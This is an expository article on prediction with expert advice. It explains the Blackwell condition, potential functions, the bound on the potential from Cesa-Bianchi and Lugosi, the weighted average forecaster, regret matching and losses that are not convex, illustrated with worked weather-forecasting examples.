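# The Blackwell condition and potential-based algorithms for prediction with expert advice

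## Prediction with expert advice and the regret vector

Prediction with expert advice is a sequential decision problem in which a forecaster predicts a sequence one element at a time. Before each prediction, it sees the predictions of several other forecasters, called experts. The forecaster aims for a total loss close to that of the best expert, without knowing in advance which expert that will be. One family of algorithms tracks how far the forecaster has fallen behind each expert, combines these amounts into a single number using a potential function, and chooses each prediction so that this number cannot grow quickly. The rule for choosing predictions is called the Blackwell condition, after the statistician David Blackwell.

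Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* gives the example of a driver who chooses a route to work each morning. The routes are the experts, and the driver does well if the total travel time is close to that of the best single route in hindsight.

The classical statistical approach to such a problem is to assume that the outcomes come from a stationary random process, estimate the properties of that process from past data, and derive a prediction rule from the estimates. Prediction with expert advice drops this assumption. The outcomes may follow a fixed rule, be random, or be chosen by an opponent who knows the forecaster's method. Without a probability model there is no expected loss to minimise, so the forecaster's performance is measured against that of the experts. Any guarantee is therefore relative, and if all the experts are poor, a forecaster that matches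 the best of them may be poor as well.

### The protocol

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) describes the problem as a repeated game between the forecaster and an environment. Both know the set D of permitted predictions, the set Y of possible outcomes, the loss function ℓ and the number N of experts. Round t runs as follows.

1. The environment chooses the outcome y_t, keeps it hidden, and reveals the experts' advice f_{1,t}, …, f_{N,t}.
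2. The forecaster announces its prediction p̂_t.
3. The environment reveals y_t.
4. The forecaster incurs the loss ℓ(p̂_t, y_t), and each expert i incurs the loss ℓ(f_{i,t}, y_t).

After step 4, the forecaster knows every expert's loss, including the losses of experts whose advice it ignored. An expert can be anything that delivers a prediction on time, such as a person with private information, a program whose workings are unknown, or a statistical model with particular parameter values. It can also be a fixed action, like always taking the same road.

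### Loss and regret

The basic theory assumes that the loss function takes values between 0 and 1, so no single round can add more than 1 to the total loss. It also assumes that the loss is convex in the prediction, which means that the loss of a weighted average of predictions never exceeds the same weighted average of their losses. The absolute loss |p̂ − y| and the square loss (p̂ − y)² satisfy both conditions when predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

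When the loss is convex in the prediction, a weighted average of the experts' predictions has a loss no greater than the weighted average of their losses, and sometimes it does better than every expert. Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1. Under the square loss, each expert loses n/2 over an even number n of rounds, while a forecaster that always predicts ½ loses n/4.

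Write L̂_n for the forecaster's cumulative loss after n rounds and L_{i,n} for that of expert i. The instantaneous regret with respect to expert i in round t is

r_{i,t} = ℓ(p̂_t, y_t) − ℓ(f_{i,t}, y_t),

which is positive when the expert did better than the forecaster. The N values for one round form the instantaneous regret vector r_t, and the sum r_1 + … + r_t is the regret vector R_t. Its i-th entry after n rounds is L̂_n − L_{i,n}. The word "regret" on its own means the largest entry of R_n, the forecaster's excess over the best expert.

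Suppose two weather forecasters, A and B, each state a probability of rain. The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

| Round | A | B | Prediction | Outcome | Loss of forecaster, A, B | r_t | R_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | rain | 0.4, 0.1, 0.7 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, −0.3) |
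| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | dry | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | (0, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.1) |

After two rounds the forecaster has lost 1.2, A has lost 0.9 and B 1.1, so the regret is 0.3.

Every loss lies between 0 and 1, so the regret after n rounds is at most n. The forecaster aims for regret that grows more slowly than n, so that the regret per round tends to zero. It must achieve this for every sequence of outcomes and every pattern of advice, at a rate that does not depend on either. For bounded convex losses, it can achieve regret of order √n.

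### Averaging the advice or drawing an action

The forecaster can blend the experts' predictions only if the set D contains their averages, and in some problems it does not. For example, if the forecaster must answer yes or no and loses 1 for each mistake, it cannot answer with an average of the two.

A weighted vote is the natural substitute. Every expert starts with weight 1, each mistake multiplies an expert's weight by some β between 0 and 1, and the forecaster sides with the heavier camp. Whenever the forecaster errs, at least half of the total weight sat with experts who erred too, so the total shrinks to at most (1 + β)/2 of its previous size. The best expert, with m* mistakes, still holds weight β^(m*). Since this cannot exceed the total, the forecaster makes at most

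[log₂ N + m* log₂(1/β)] / log₂(2/(1 + β))

mistakes. With 16 experts, of whom the best errs 100 times, and β = ½, the bound comes to 250. The number of experts hardly matters here. The trouble is the coefficient of m*, which stays above 2 for every β, so the bound still allows the regret to grow in proportion to n.

Every other deterministic rule has the same weakness. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider two experts, one who always predicts 0 and one who always predicts 1. An environment that can compute the forecaster's next prediction chooses the opposite outcome every time, so the forecaster errs in all n rounds. One of the two experts is right in at least half of the rounds, so the regret is at least n/2.

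The way out is to randomise. The forecaster chooses a probability distribution p_t = (p_{1,t}, …, p_{N,t}) over N actions and draws one of them. The environment may know the distribution and all earlier draws, but it has to settle y_t without knowing the current draw. The expected loss in the round is

ℓ(p_t, y_t) = Σ p_{i,t} ℓ(i, y_t).

This expression is linear in p_t, and therefore convex, whatever the original loss. An average of distributions is also a distribution. The randomised problem is therefore a case of the averaging problem in which the prediction is the distribution p_t and r_{i,t} = ℓ(p_t, y_t) − ℓ(i, y_t). This also covers experts whose advice changes, if action i means "follow expert i in this round".

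Unlucky draws can push the forecaster's actual loss above the sum of its expected losses, but with probability at least 1 − δ the excess is at most √((n/2) ln(1/δ)). For fixed δ, this bound grows only with the square root of n. It is about 152 for n = 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01.

Game theorists use slightly different conventions. In *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) use payoffs instead of losses and averages instead of sums. They define the regret for an action as the change in a player's average payoff to date if the player had always chosen that action, which corresponds to an entry of R_t divided by t. They call a strategy Hannan-consistent if no such regret remains positive in the long run. Both conventions hold the outcomes fixed in this comparison, even though an opponent who reacts might have responded differently if the player had always chosen another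 action.

### A picture with two experts

With two experts, A and B, the regret vector is a point in the plane whose horizontal coordinate is the regret towards A and whose vertical coordinate is the regret towards B. The point starts at the origin and moves by r_t in round t. Drifting far to the right or far upwards is bad because it means an expert is well ahead of the forecaster, while drifting left or down does no harm. The forecaster's prediction narrows the possible steps, and the outcome then determines which of them the point takes.

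After the two rounds in the table, the regret vector is (0.3, 0.1). Suppose that in round 3 A announces 0.6 and B announces 0.2. If the forecaster predicts 0.5, rain adds (0.1, −0.3) to the vector and a dry day adds (−0.1, 0.3). Either way, one regret rises and the other falls. The potential Φ combines the two regrets into a single number, so the forecaster can weigh the rise against the fall. One simple choice of Φ is the sum of the squares of the positive entries, which at (0.3, 0.1) is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

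The points at which Φ has the same value form a level curve. In the quadrant where both regrets are positive, the curve for 0.10 is a quarter of a circle around the origin, with radius about 0.32. The gradient ∇Φ is the vector of slopes of Φ, one for each expert. At each point on the curve, the gradient is perpendicular to the curve and points in the direction in which Φ rises fastest. At (0.3, 0.1) the gradient is (0.6, 0.2), so a little extra regret towards A raises Φ about three times as much as the same amount towards B.

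The inner product of the gradient and a step, ∇Φ · r, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. To first order, it equals the change in Φ that the step causes. It is positive if the step points outwards across the level curve, negative if it points inwards, and zero if it runs along the tangent. For the prediction 0.5, the inner product is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0 if it rains, and it is also 0 if the day is dry.

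If the forecaster copies B and predicts 0.2, a dry day would give the step (−0.4, 0), an inner product of −0.24 and a much smaller potential. Rain would give the step (0.4, 0), an inner product of +0.24 and a potential of 0.50, five times its previous value. Copying B therefore lowers the potential only if the day is dry. The Blackwell condition rules out such predictions because it requires an inner product of at most 0 for every possible outcome.

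The potential can rise even when the Blackwell condition holds. The level curve bends away from its tangent, so a step along the tangent ends outside the curve. After the prediction 0.5, rain moves the point to (0.4, −0.2) and raises Φ to 0.16, while a dry day moves it to (0.2, 0.4) and raises Φ to 0.20. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi draw a case in which the potential rises even though the inner product is negative.

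Reducing the regrets to a single number Φ serves two purposes. First, no regret in the example can exceed √Φ, so an upper bound on Φ bounds every regret at once, however many experts there are. Second, the gradient of Φ determines how much weight the forecaster should currently give each expert. The largest regret is a more obvious single number, but its slope is zero for every expert except the current leader, and it jumps whenever the lead changes. A player guided by it always picks the action with the largest regret. This is fictitious play, a classical rule in game theory, and Hart and Mas-Colell point out that it is not Hannan-consistent. A smooth potential shifts weight gradually from one expert to another.

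### Origins

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, proved a theorem on games with vector payoffs that yields a strategy with vanishing regret per round. James Hannan published a randomised strategy with the same property in 1957. His bound grows with √n, like later ones, but it is proportional to the number of actions rather than to the square root of its logarithm. Few people besides his students knew the details, perhaps because of his cryptic style and notation, as Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) suggest in *A Conversation with James Hannan*. Computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s. By then, De Santis, Markowski and Wegman, Littlestone and Warmuth, and Vovk had independently developed prediction with expert advice in machine learning, in the years around 1990. Littlestone, Warmuth and Vovk used weights that fall exponentially with an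 expert's losses. Among economists, Hart and Mas-Colell proposed regret matching, which plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. They then extended Blackwell's strategy to a class of strategies with potentials, after noticing that the vector payoff could be "simply the vector of regrets". Grove, Littlestone and Schuurmans had meanwhile used the same condition to analyse relatives of the perceptron, an early algorithm for learning to classify. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001), in *Potential-Based Algorithms in Online Prediction and Game Theory*, brought these lines of work into one framework. They published a journal version in 2003 and developed the theory further in their 2006 book.

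## The Blackwell condition and how it bounds the potential

In full, the Blackwell condition for the prediction in round t is

sup_{y_t ∈ Y} ∇Φ(R_{t−1}) · r_t ≤ 0.

The supremum runs over all outcomes that could follow the prediction. The forecaster knows R_{t−1} and the experts' advice before it predicts, so it can check the condition in advance. A prediction that satisfies the condition is a conforming prediction.

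The range of predictions that satisfy the Blackwell condition depends on the loss function. In round 3 of the weather example, the regret vector is (0.3, 0.1), the gradient is (0.6, 0.2), and the experts announce 0.6 and 0.2. Under the absolute loss, a prediction p gives an inner product of 0.4 − 0.8p if it rains and 0.8p − 0.4 if the day is dry. Only p = 0.5 keeps both at or below zero. If the same regrets had arisen under the square loss, every prediction between about 0.47 and 0.53 would satisfy the condition.

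Rokhlin (2017), in *PDE Approach to the Problem of Online Prediction with Expert Advice*, considers the set of all conforming weightings of the experts. He also calls the requirement that this set is never empty the "Blackwell condition", which makes the condition a property of the loss function. Convex losses satisfy it because the average of the advice with weights proportional to the gradient always conforms. If the gradient is zero, every weighting conforms.

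### The form of the potential

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider potentials of the form

Φ(u) = ψ( φ(u_1) + … + φ(u_N) ).

The inner function φ turns each regret into a score, and the outer function ψ rescales the sum of these scores. Both are twice differentiable and nonnegative. The function φ is increasing, while ψ is strictly increasing and concave, so the slope of ψ never rises.

The sum of squared positive regrets, the simplest polynomial potential, fits this pattern with φ(x) = x² for positive x, φ(x) = 0 otherwise, and ψ(x) = x. The exponential potential has φ(x) = e^{ηx} and ψ(x) = (1/η) ln x, where η is a positive parameter called the learning rate. This ψ violates the requirement that ψ be nonnegative, since the logarithm is negative below 1, but the argument never uses the sign of ψ. The theorem below also doesn't require φ to be convex, although φ is convex for every potential-based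 forecaster in the 2006 book whose regret per round vanishes.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2.1 of the book concerns any forecaster that satisfies the Blackwell condition in every round. For every n, its regret vector obeys

Φ(R_n) ≤ Φ(0) + ½ [C(r_1) + … + C(r_n)],

where

C(r) = sup_u ψ′(Σ φ(u_i)) · Σ φ″(u_i) r_i².

The quantity C(r) limits how strongly the potential can curve upwards along a step r, wherever the step begins.

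The proof follows the potential through a single round. Since R_t = R_{t−1} + r_t, Taylor's theorem gives

Φ(R_t) = Φ(R_{t−1}) + ∇Φ(R_{t−1}) · r_t + ½ Σ_i Σ_j Φ_{ij}(ξ) r_{i,t} r_{j,t}.

Here Φ_{ij} is the second derivative of Φ with respect to u_i and u_j, and ξ is some point on the segment between R_{t−1} and R_t. The Blackwell condition ensures that the first-order term, ∇Φ(R_{t−1}) · r_t, is at most 0, so dropping it cannot decrease the right-hand side.

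The double sum remains. Write S for Σ φ(ξ_i). The first derivative of Φ with respect to u_i is ψ′(S) φ′(ξ_i) at the point ξ. Differentiating again, by the product and chain rules, splits the double sum into two pieces:

ψ″(S) · [Σ φ′(ξ_i) r_{i,t}]² + ψ′(S) · Σ φ″(ξ_i) r_{i,t}².

The piece with ψ″ contains all the products of one expert's regret with another's. Because ψ is concave, ψ″(S) is at most 0, and it multiplies a square. The whole piece is therefore at most 0 and can go too. The other piece depends on the unknown point ξ, but it cannot exceed the supremum over all points, which is C(r_t). Hence

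Φ(R_t) − Φ(R_{t−1}) ≤ ½ C(r_t).

Adding these inequalities for t = 1, …, n cancels all the intermediate potentials and leaves the theorem.

This argument depends on the forecaster's behaviour only through the sign of the first-order term. The rest uses only properties of the potential, so the theorem covers any method of finding predictions that satisfy the Blackwell condition.

The polynomial potential is not twice differentiable when a regret equals zero, because the second derivative of the squared positive part jumps from 0 to 2 there. Amy Greenwald and Casey Marks noticed this problem, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi published a correction in September 2006. The corrected regret bound for exponent p is slightly weaker, with √p in place of √(p − 1).

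One can also avoid second derivatives altogether. Greenwald, Li and Marks (2006), in *Bounds for Regret-Matching Algorithms*, analyse a general class of algorithms of this kind. Their analysis, as D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright (2019), in *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms*, restate it, starts from three functions G, g and γ that satisfy

G(x + y) ≤ G(x) + g(x) · y + γ(y)

for all x and y. Here G is the potential, g takes the place of its gradient, and γ that of ½C. For the sum of squared positive regrets, the inequality follows from an elementary fact about single numbers: (a + r)₊² ≤ a₊² + 2a₊r + r², where the subscript + denotes the positive part. It holds with equality when a and a + r are both positive, and it needs no derivative at zero. The potential can therefore rise by at most Σ r_{i,t}² in a round, which is the value of ½C(r_t) that the theorem would have given. For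 exponents above 2, the bound that D'Orazio and colleagues derive in this way keeps the original factor p − 1.

### Why the outer function matters

The outer function ψ does not affect the predictions. Every entry of the gradient contains the same positive factor ψ′(S), which cancels when the forecaster divides the weights by their total. The factor also leaves the sign of the inner product unchanged, so the same predictions satisfy the Blackwell condition for every ψ.

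Two choices of ψ can give exactly the same predictions but different bounds. With φ(x) = e^{ηx} and ψ(x) = x, the second derivative of φ grows without limit as the regrets grow, so C is infinite and the theorem gives no information. With the same φ and ψ(x) = (1/η) ln x, the factor ψ′(S) = 1/(ηS), where S is the sum of φ over the regrets, offsets this growth. C(r) is then η times the largest r_i², which is at most η for losses between 0 and 1.

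C can also be infinite if ψ flattens the potential too much. If ψ is the square root, for example, the sum of squares becomes the ordinary length of the vector of positive regrets. Near the origin, the level curves of this length are tight circles and its curvature has no upper limit, so C is infinite. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi leave it as an exercise to derive a similar regret bound from such a potential. The plain sum of squares avoids the problem because its curvature is the same everywhere in the quadrant of positive regrets.

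### From the potential to the regret

Since φ is increasing and nonnegative, the score of the largest regret is at most the sum of all the scores. Applying ψ to both sides gives

ψ(φ(max_i R_{i,n})) ≤ Φ(R_n).

If both functions have inverses, the regret is therefore at most φ^{−1}(ψ^{−1}(Φ(R_n))). The squared positive part has no inverse because it maps all negative numbers to 0, but no regret can exceed √Φ(R_n) in that case, as in the weather example.

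When Φ is the sum of squares, Φ(0) = 0, and each round adds at most Σ r_{i,t}² ≤ N if losses lie between 0 and 1. So Φ(R_n) ≤ nN, and the regret is at most √(nN). With two experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 141.

The exponential potential gives the same growth rate, but the forecaster has to make η smaller when n is larger. Here ψ(φ(x)) = x, so the regret is at most the potential itself, not its square root. The theorem therefore bounds the regret by (ln N)/η + nη/2, which grows linearly with n if η is fixed.

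The form ψ(Σ φ) is convenient for these calculations but not essential. Rokhlin allows any twice continuously differentiable potential that meets three requirements. It must not decrease when a regret increases, it must be at least as large as the largest regret, and its second-order term must be at most some constant c for every step with entries between −1 and 1. He divides all regrets by √n, which shrinks each step by the same factor and its second-order term by a factor of n. Over n rounds these terms add up to at most c. A conforming forecaster's regret is then at most (c + Φ(0))√n. *New Potential-Based Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2019) uses potentials that also vary with the time left in the game.

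### How far the potential can rise

The theorem allows the potential to rise by up to ½C(r_t) in each round, so its upper bound on Φ(R_n) grows as these increments accumulate.

In an example with two experts and the absolute loss, expert A always predicts 1, expert B always predicts 0, and the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0. The forecaster uses the sum-of-squares potential, so its weights are proportional to the experts' positive regrets. In the first round neither expert has positive regret, and the forecaster predicts ½. The last column of the table gives the theorem's upper bound, the running total of Σ r_{i,t}².

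| Round | Prediction | Outcome | r_t | R_t | Φ(R_t) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0 | (−0.25, 0.75) | (1.25, 1.25) | 3.125 | 4.125 |

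In all six rounds, the inner product of the gradient and the step is 0 and the potential rises. In rounds 1 and 2 it rises by less than the theorem's limit, because B's regret is partly below zero, where the potential is flat. From round 3 onwards, each rise equals the limit. If the outcomes keep alternating, both regrets grow roughly as ½√n. After 10,000 rounds they are about 50, below the guaranteed bound of 141.

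Without the condition, the potential can grow much faster. Suppose A is right in every round, B is wrong in every round, and the forecaster copies B. Its regret towards A after t rounds is t, and the potential is t². Round t adds 2t − 1 to the potential, of which 1 comes from the curvature and 2(t − 1) from the first-order term, which grows with the regret already accumulated. After n rounds the potential is n², whereas a forecaster that satisfies the condition keeps it below 2n with two experts.

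Round 3 of the weather example shows that the potential can rise even when the inner product is strictly negative. Suppose again that the same regrets had arisen under the square loss, and that the forecaster predicts 0.5. The step is (0.09, −0.39) if it rains and (−0.11, 0.21) if it stays dry. The inner product is −0.024 in both cases, yet the potential rises from 0.10 to about 0.15 after rain and about 0.13 after a dry day.

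The proof discards this negative amount, and for some losses that is wasteful. A loss is exp-concave for a given η if e^{−ηℓ(p,y)} is a concave function of the prediction p for every outcome y. The square loss on the interval from 0 to 1 has this property for every η up to ½. When the forecaster averages the advice with exponential weights, concavity implies that its own value of e^{−ηℓ} is at least the weighted average of the experts' values. Rearranging this inequality gives

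Σ e^{ηR_{i,t}} ≤ Σ e^{ηR_{i,t−1}}.

The exponential potential therefore never increases, so the regret stays below (ln N)/η regardless of the number of rounds. For the square loss and 16 experts, this limit is about 5.5. Theorem 2.1 still applies to this forecaster, but its bound is far too loose.

### Doing well without the condition

The Blackwell condition is sufficient for the bound on the potential, but it is not necessary for low regret, either on one sequence or over all sequences.

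A forecaster that violates the Blackwell condition can still, by luck, have no regret on a single sequence. Suppose that in the weather example a forecaster copies B from the start, and that round 3 turns out dry. B loses 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 in the three rounds, a total of 1.3, while A loses 1.5, so the copier has no regret. It violated the condition for the sum of squares in rounds 2 and 3, because A was ahead and rain would have increased A's lead. The weighted average forecaster satisfied the condition in every round, but it lost 1.7 and has a regret of 0.4. If rounds 2 and 3 had both been rainy, the copier's regret would have been 1.4 and the weighted average forecaster's 0.3.

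A forecaster can also violate the Blackwell condition and still have a guarantee for every sequence. The greedy forecaster, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse for convex potentials, chooses the prediction that minimises the largest potential any outcome could produce. In round 3 under the absolute loss, it predicts about 0.48, which limits the potential after the round to about 0.177, compared with 0.20 for the conforming prediction of 0.5. But 0.48 violates the condition because rain would make the inner product slightly positive.

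If some prediction guarantees that the potential rises by at most a certain amount, the greedy prediction guarantees the same. The bounds for the weighted average forecaster therefore also hold for the greedy forecaster with the same potential. However, the greedy forecaster generally has to solve a minimisation problem in every round.

The proof also works if the Blackwell condition is slightly violated. If the inner product in round t is at most ε_t instead of at most 0, the upper bound on the potential grows by ε_1 + … + ε_n. D'Orazio and colleagues use this version for forecasters that estimate their regrets, for example with a regression model when a table of regrets would be too large to store. They bound ε_t by a constant times the total error in the weights before normalisation.

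For regret matching, *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) shows that the regret per round still vanishes if the sum of the violations grows more slowly than n². This is because the regret is at most √Φ(R_n), so it grows more slowly than n whenever the potential grows more slowly than n². The exponential potential bounds the regret directly, without a square root, so the sum has to grow more slowly than n. D'Orazio and colleagues point out that this does not make regret matching more robust in every case. Its weights before normalisation grow with the regrets, and errors in them can grow as well, whereas the entries of the exponential potential's gradient always sum to 1.

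The multilinear forecaster, which Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz introduced, does not use a potential. When losses lie between 0 and 1, every expert starts with weight 1, and after each round the forecaster multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round and η is below ½. It predicts with the weighted average of the experts' advice.

These weights are not a function of the regret vector. With η = 0.4, an expert with losses of 0.5 and 0.5 has weight 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while an expert with losses of 1 and 0 has weight 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, even though the forecaster has the same regret towards both. Because the loss is convex, the inner product of the weights and r_t is still at most 0, as in the Blackwell condition. But the weights are not the gradient of any function of the regrets, so Theorem 2.1 does not apply.

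The proof tracks the total weight W_n instead. The total starts at N, and by convexity its logarithm falls by at least η times the forecaster's loss in each round. On the other hand, W_n is at least the weight of any single expert. The inequality ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z², valid for z ≥ −½, gives a lower limit for that weight. Combining the two limits on ln W_n shows that the regret towards expert i is at most

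(ln N)/η + η Σ_t ℓ(f_{i,t}, y_t)².

The sum contains squared losses, so the bound is especially good when the best expert loses a little in every round. Suppose the best of 16 experts loses 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds. Its total loss is 1,000, but its squared losses sum to only 100. With the best η, about 0.17, the bound is about 33. For exponential weights tuned to the best expert's total loss, the corresponding bound in the book is about 77. Both tunings require knowing the relevant total in advance.

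## Finding a prediction that satisfies the condition

Theorem 2.1 assumes that the forecaster's prediction satisfies the condition in every round. If the loss is convex, the forecaster can find such a prediction by averaging the experts' advice with weights taken from the gradient. This method is the weighted average forecaster of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. Round t runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient ∇Φ(R_{t−1}) and write w_i for its i-th entry.
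2. Check that no entry is negative, and let W be the sum of the entries.
3. If W is positive, give expert i the weight w_i/W. If W is zero, choose any weights that sum to 1.
4. Predict the weighted average of the advice, p̂_t = Σ (w_i/W) f_{i,t}.
5. When the outcome arrives, compute r_t and add it to the regret vector.

In round 3 of the weather example, the gradient is (0.6, 0.2), so the weights are ¾ and ¼. The experts' advice is 0.6 and 0.2, and its weighted average is 0.5. The number of operations per round is proportional to the number of experts.

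For potentials of the form ψ(Σ φ), the forecaster can skip the check in step 2, because φ and ψ are increasing and the gradient therefore has no negative entries. The forecaster can also skip step 3 for the potentials in *New Potential-Based Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, because adding a constant c to every regret adds c to the potential, so the entries of its gradient sum to 1. The exponential potential has this property, unlike the sum of squares.

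If the gradient of the potential has negative entries, a prediction that satisfies the condition may not exist. For example, a forecaster could use the sum of the squares of all regrets, including the negative ones, as its potential. After round 1 of the weather example, the regret vector is (0.3, −0.3) and the gradient is (0.6, −0.6). The gradient's entries sum to zero, so the forecaster's own loss cancels out of the inner product, which is 0.6 times the difference between B's loss and A's. In round 2 the experts announce 0.8 and 0.4. If it rains, the inner product is 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.24 whatever the forecaster predicts, so no prediction satisfies the condition.

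### Why the average conforms

Lemma 2.1 of the 2006 book states that the weighted average forecaster satisfies the Blackwell condition if the loss is convex in the prediction. The proof uses this convexity in the form of Jensen's inequality. For any outcome y,

ℓ(p̂_t, y) ≤ Σ (w_i/W) ℓ(f_{i,t}, y).

Multiplying by W and moving everything to the left gives

W ℓ(p̂_t, y) − Σ w_i ℓ(f_{i,t}, y) ≤ 0.

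Since W is the sum of the w_i, the left-hand side equals Σ w_i [ℓ(p̂_t, y) − ℓ(f_{i,t}, y)], which is ∇Φ(R_{t−1}) · r_t when the outcome is y. The argument works for every y, so the supremum over outcomes is at most 0. If W is zero, every w_i is zero, so the inner product is also zero.

Suppose two experts, each with weight ½, predict 0 and 1, and the forecaster predicts 0.5 under the square loss. If the outcome is 1, the forecaster loses 0.25 while the experts lose 1 and 0, so r_t = (−0.75, 0.25) and the weighted sum is ½ × (−0.75) + ½ × 0.25 = −0.25. The outcome 0 swaps the two entries and gives the same sum. Under the absolute loss, r_t would be (−0.5, 0.5) for outcome 1, with a weighted sum of 0.

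For the square loss, there is a simple formula for the gap in Jensen's inequality. Expanding the squares shows that the weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, is

−Σ (w_i/W)(f_{i,t} − p̂_t)²,

whatever the outcome. This is minus the weighted variance of the advice. The more the experts disagree, the further the inner product falls below zero.

### When several predictions conform

When the inner product is negative, the forecaster can predict something other than the average. In the square-loss example with advice 0 and 1, every prediction between about 0.29 and 0.71 satisfies the condition. If the experts instead predict 0.4 and 0.6, the range shrinks to between 0.49 and 0.51, and if they agree, only their common prediction satisfies the condition.

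Rokhlin's regret bound holds for any rule that in each round picks a member of Γ, the set of weightings that satisfy the Blackwell condition. The forecaster can therefore choose among them for another purpose, such as changing its prediction as little as possible between rounds. If the loss is convex, Γ is convex too, so any mixture of two weightings in Γ is also in Γ. However, finding members other than the normalised gradient takes extra work and does not improve the bound.

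When no regret is positive, as in the first round, the gradient of a polynomial potential is zero and Γ contains every weighting. The gradient of the exponential potential is never zero. Equal weights are the usual choice at a zero gradient, but the theory holds for any choice. Hart and Mas-Colell likewise place no requirement on a player whose average payoff vector is already in the target set, which here is the set of vectors with no positive regret.

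### Losses that are not convex

Dividing the Blackwell condition by W gives an equivalent requirement that the prediction's loss be at most the weighted average of the experts' losses for every outcome. The average of the experts' advice is one candidate. Kalnishkan and Vyugin (2007), in *The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability*, search for a prediction that meets this requirement. Their algorithm computes the weighted average of the experts' losses for each of M possible outcomes, then solves M inequalities to find a prediction whose loss is at most the corresponding average for each outcome. Computing the averages takes a number of operations proportional to M times N, and the number needed to solve the inequalities depends on the loss function.

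This can succeed where averaging the advice fails. Suppose a forecaster who announces p loses p² if the outcome is 0 and 1 − p² if it is 1. The second loss is not convex in p. If two equally weighted experts announce 0 and 1, the weighted average of their losses is ½ for either outcome. Averaging their advice gives the prediction 0.5, which violates the condition because it loses 0.75 if the outcome is 1. The prediction √½, about 0.71, satisfies the condition because it loses ½ for either outcome.

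Kalnishkan and Vyugin also identify the losses for which this works. With two outcomes, each prediction is a point in the plane whose coordinates are its losses for outcome 0 and outcome 1. These points, together with every point that is at least as bad as one of them in both coordinates, form a region. For a bounded loss, a prediction satisfying the Blackwell condition exists for all weights and all advice exactly when this region is convex. If it is not convex, switching to another deterministic method does not give sublinear regret, because two experts who never change their advice are enough for the environment to force a regret of at least θn on any deterministic forecaster, where θ is a positive constant.

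The zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, is such a case if the forecaster must answer 0 or 1. The two answers correspond to the points (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose midpoint (½, ½) lies outside the region. Suppose there are two experts, each with weight ½, and one says 0 while the other says 1.

| Answer | Worst outcome | r_t | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | ½ |
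| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | ½ |

Neither answer satisfies the condition. Unequal weights do not help unless one expert has all the weight, because whichever answer the forecaster gives, the expert who gave the other answer may be right.

These violations are also too large for the theorem to apply. Suppose the potential is the sum of squares, and the environment makes the forecaster err in every round while each expert is right about half of the time. After t rounds, both regrets are about t/2 and the gradient is about (t, t), so the next violation is about t. Over n rounds the violations add up to about n²/2, but the tolerance result in *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* requires their sum to grow more slowly than n².

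### Drawing an action at random

The forecaster can avoid this problem by drawing its answer at random. Suppose that it draws action i with probability p_i = w_i/W, and that r_t measures its expected loss against the loss of each action. For any outcome y,

Σ w_i r_{i,t} = W Σ p_i ℓ(i, y) − Σ w_i ℓ(i, y) = 0,

because W p_i = w_i. The Blackwell condition therefore holds with equality for every loss vector, whether or not the original loss is convex. In the zero-one example the forecaster gives each answer with probability ½, and its expected loss is ½ for either outcome. If the outcome is 1, the step is (−½, ½) and the weighted sum is 0. In the geometric picture, as Kalnishkan and Vyugin observe, randomising has essentially the same effect as replacing the region by its convex hull, which contains the missing midpoint.

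If every loss vector with entries between 0 and 1 is possible, no other distribution satisfies the condition. When action i loses 1 and all other actions lose 0, the condition requires W p_i ≤ w_i. This must hold for every i, but both sides sum to W over all actions, so each inequality must be an equality. For other forms of regret, normalising the weights may not be enough, and the forecaster may have to solve a small game or find the stationary distribution of a Markov chain.

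When the condition holds with equality, the first-order term is 0. A convex potential then cannot fall in any round, because a convex function never lies below its tangent. Under regret matching, this means that once one of the expected regrets is positive, the sum of squares stays positive and the gradient is never zero again.

Regret matching can still change its probabilities sharply when all regrets are small. With two actions, the regret vector (0.01, 0) puts all the probability on the first action and (0, 0.01) puts all of it on the second. *Regret Matching+* (2023) examines this instability in a variant of regret matching that resets negative accumulated regrets to zero. Large jumps occur only near the origin, where the player has little regret, so they do not harm the player's own guarantee, but they can harm an opponent who is also learning by making the opponent's losses hard to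 predict. In experiments with a version of the algorithm that also predicts the next regret vector, one player's regret stayed near zero while the other's grew at close to √n.

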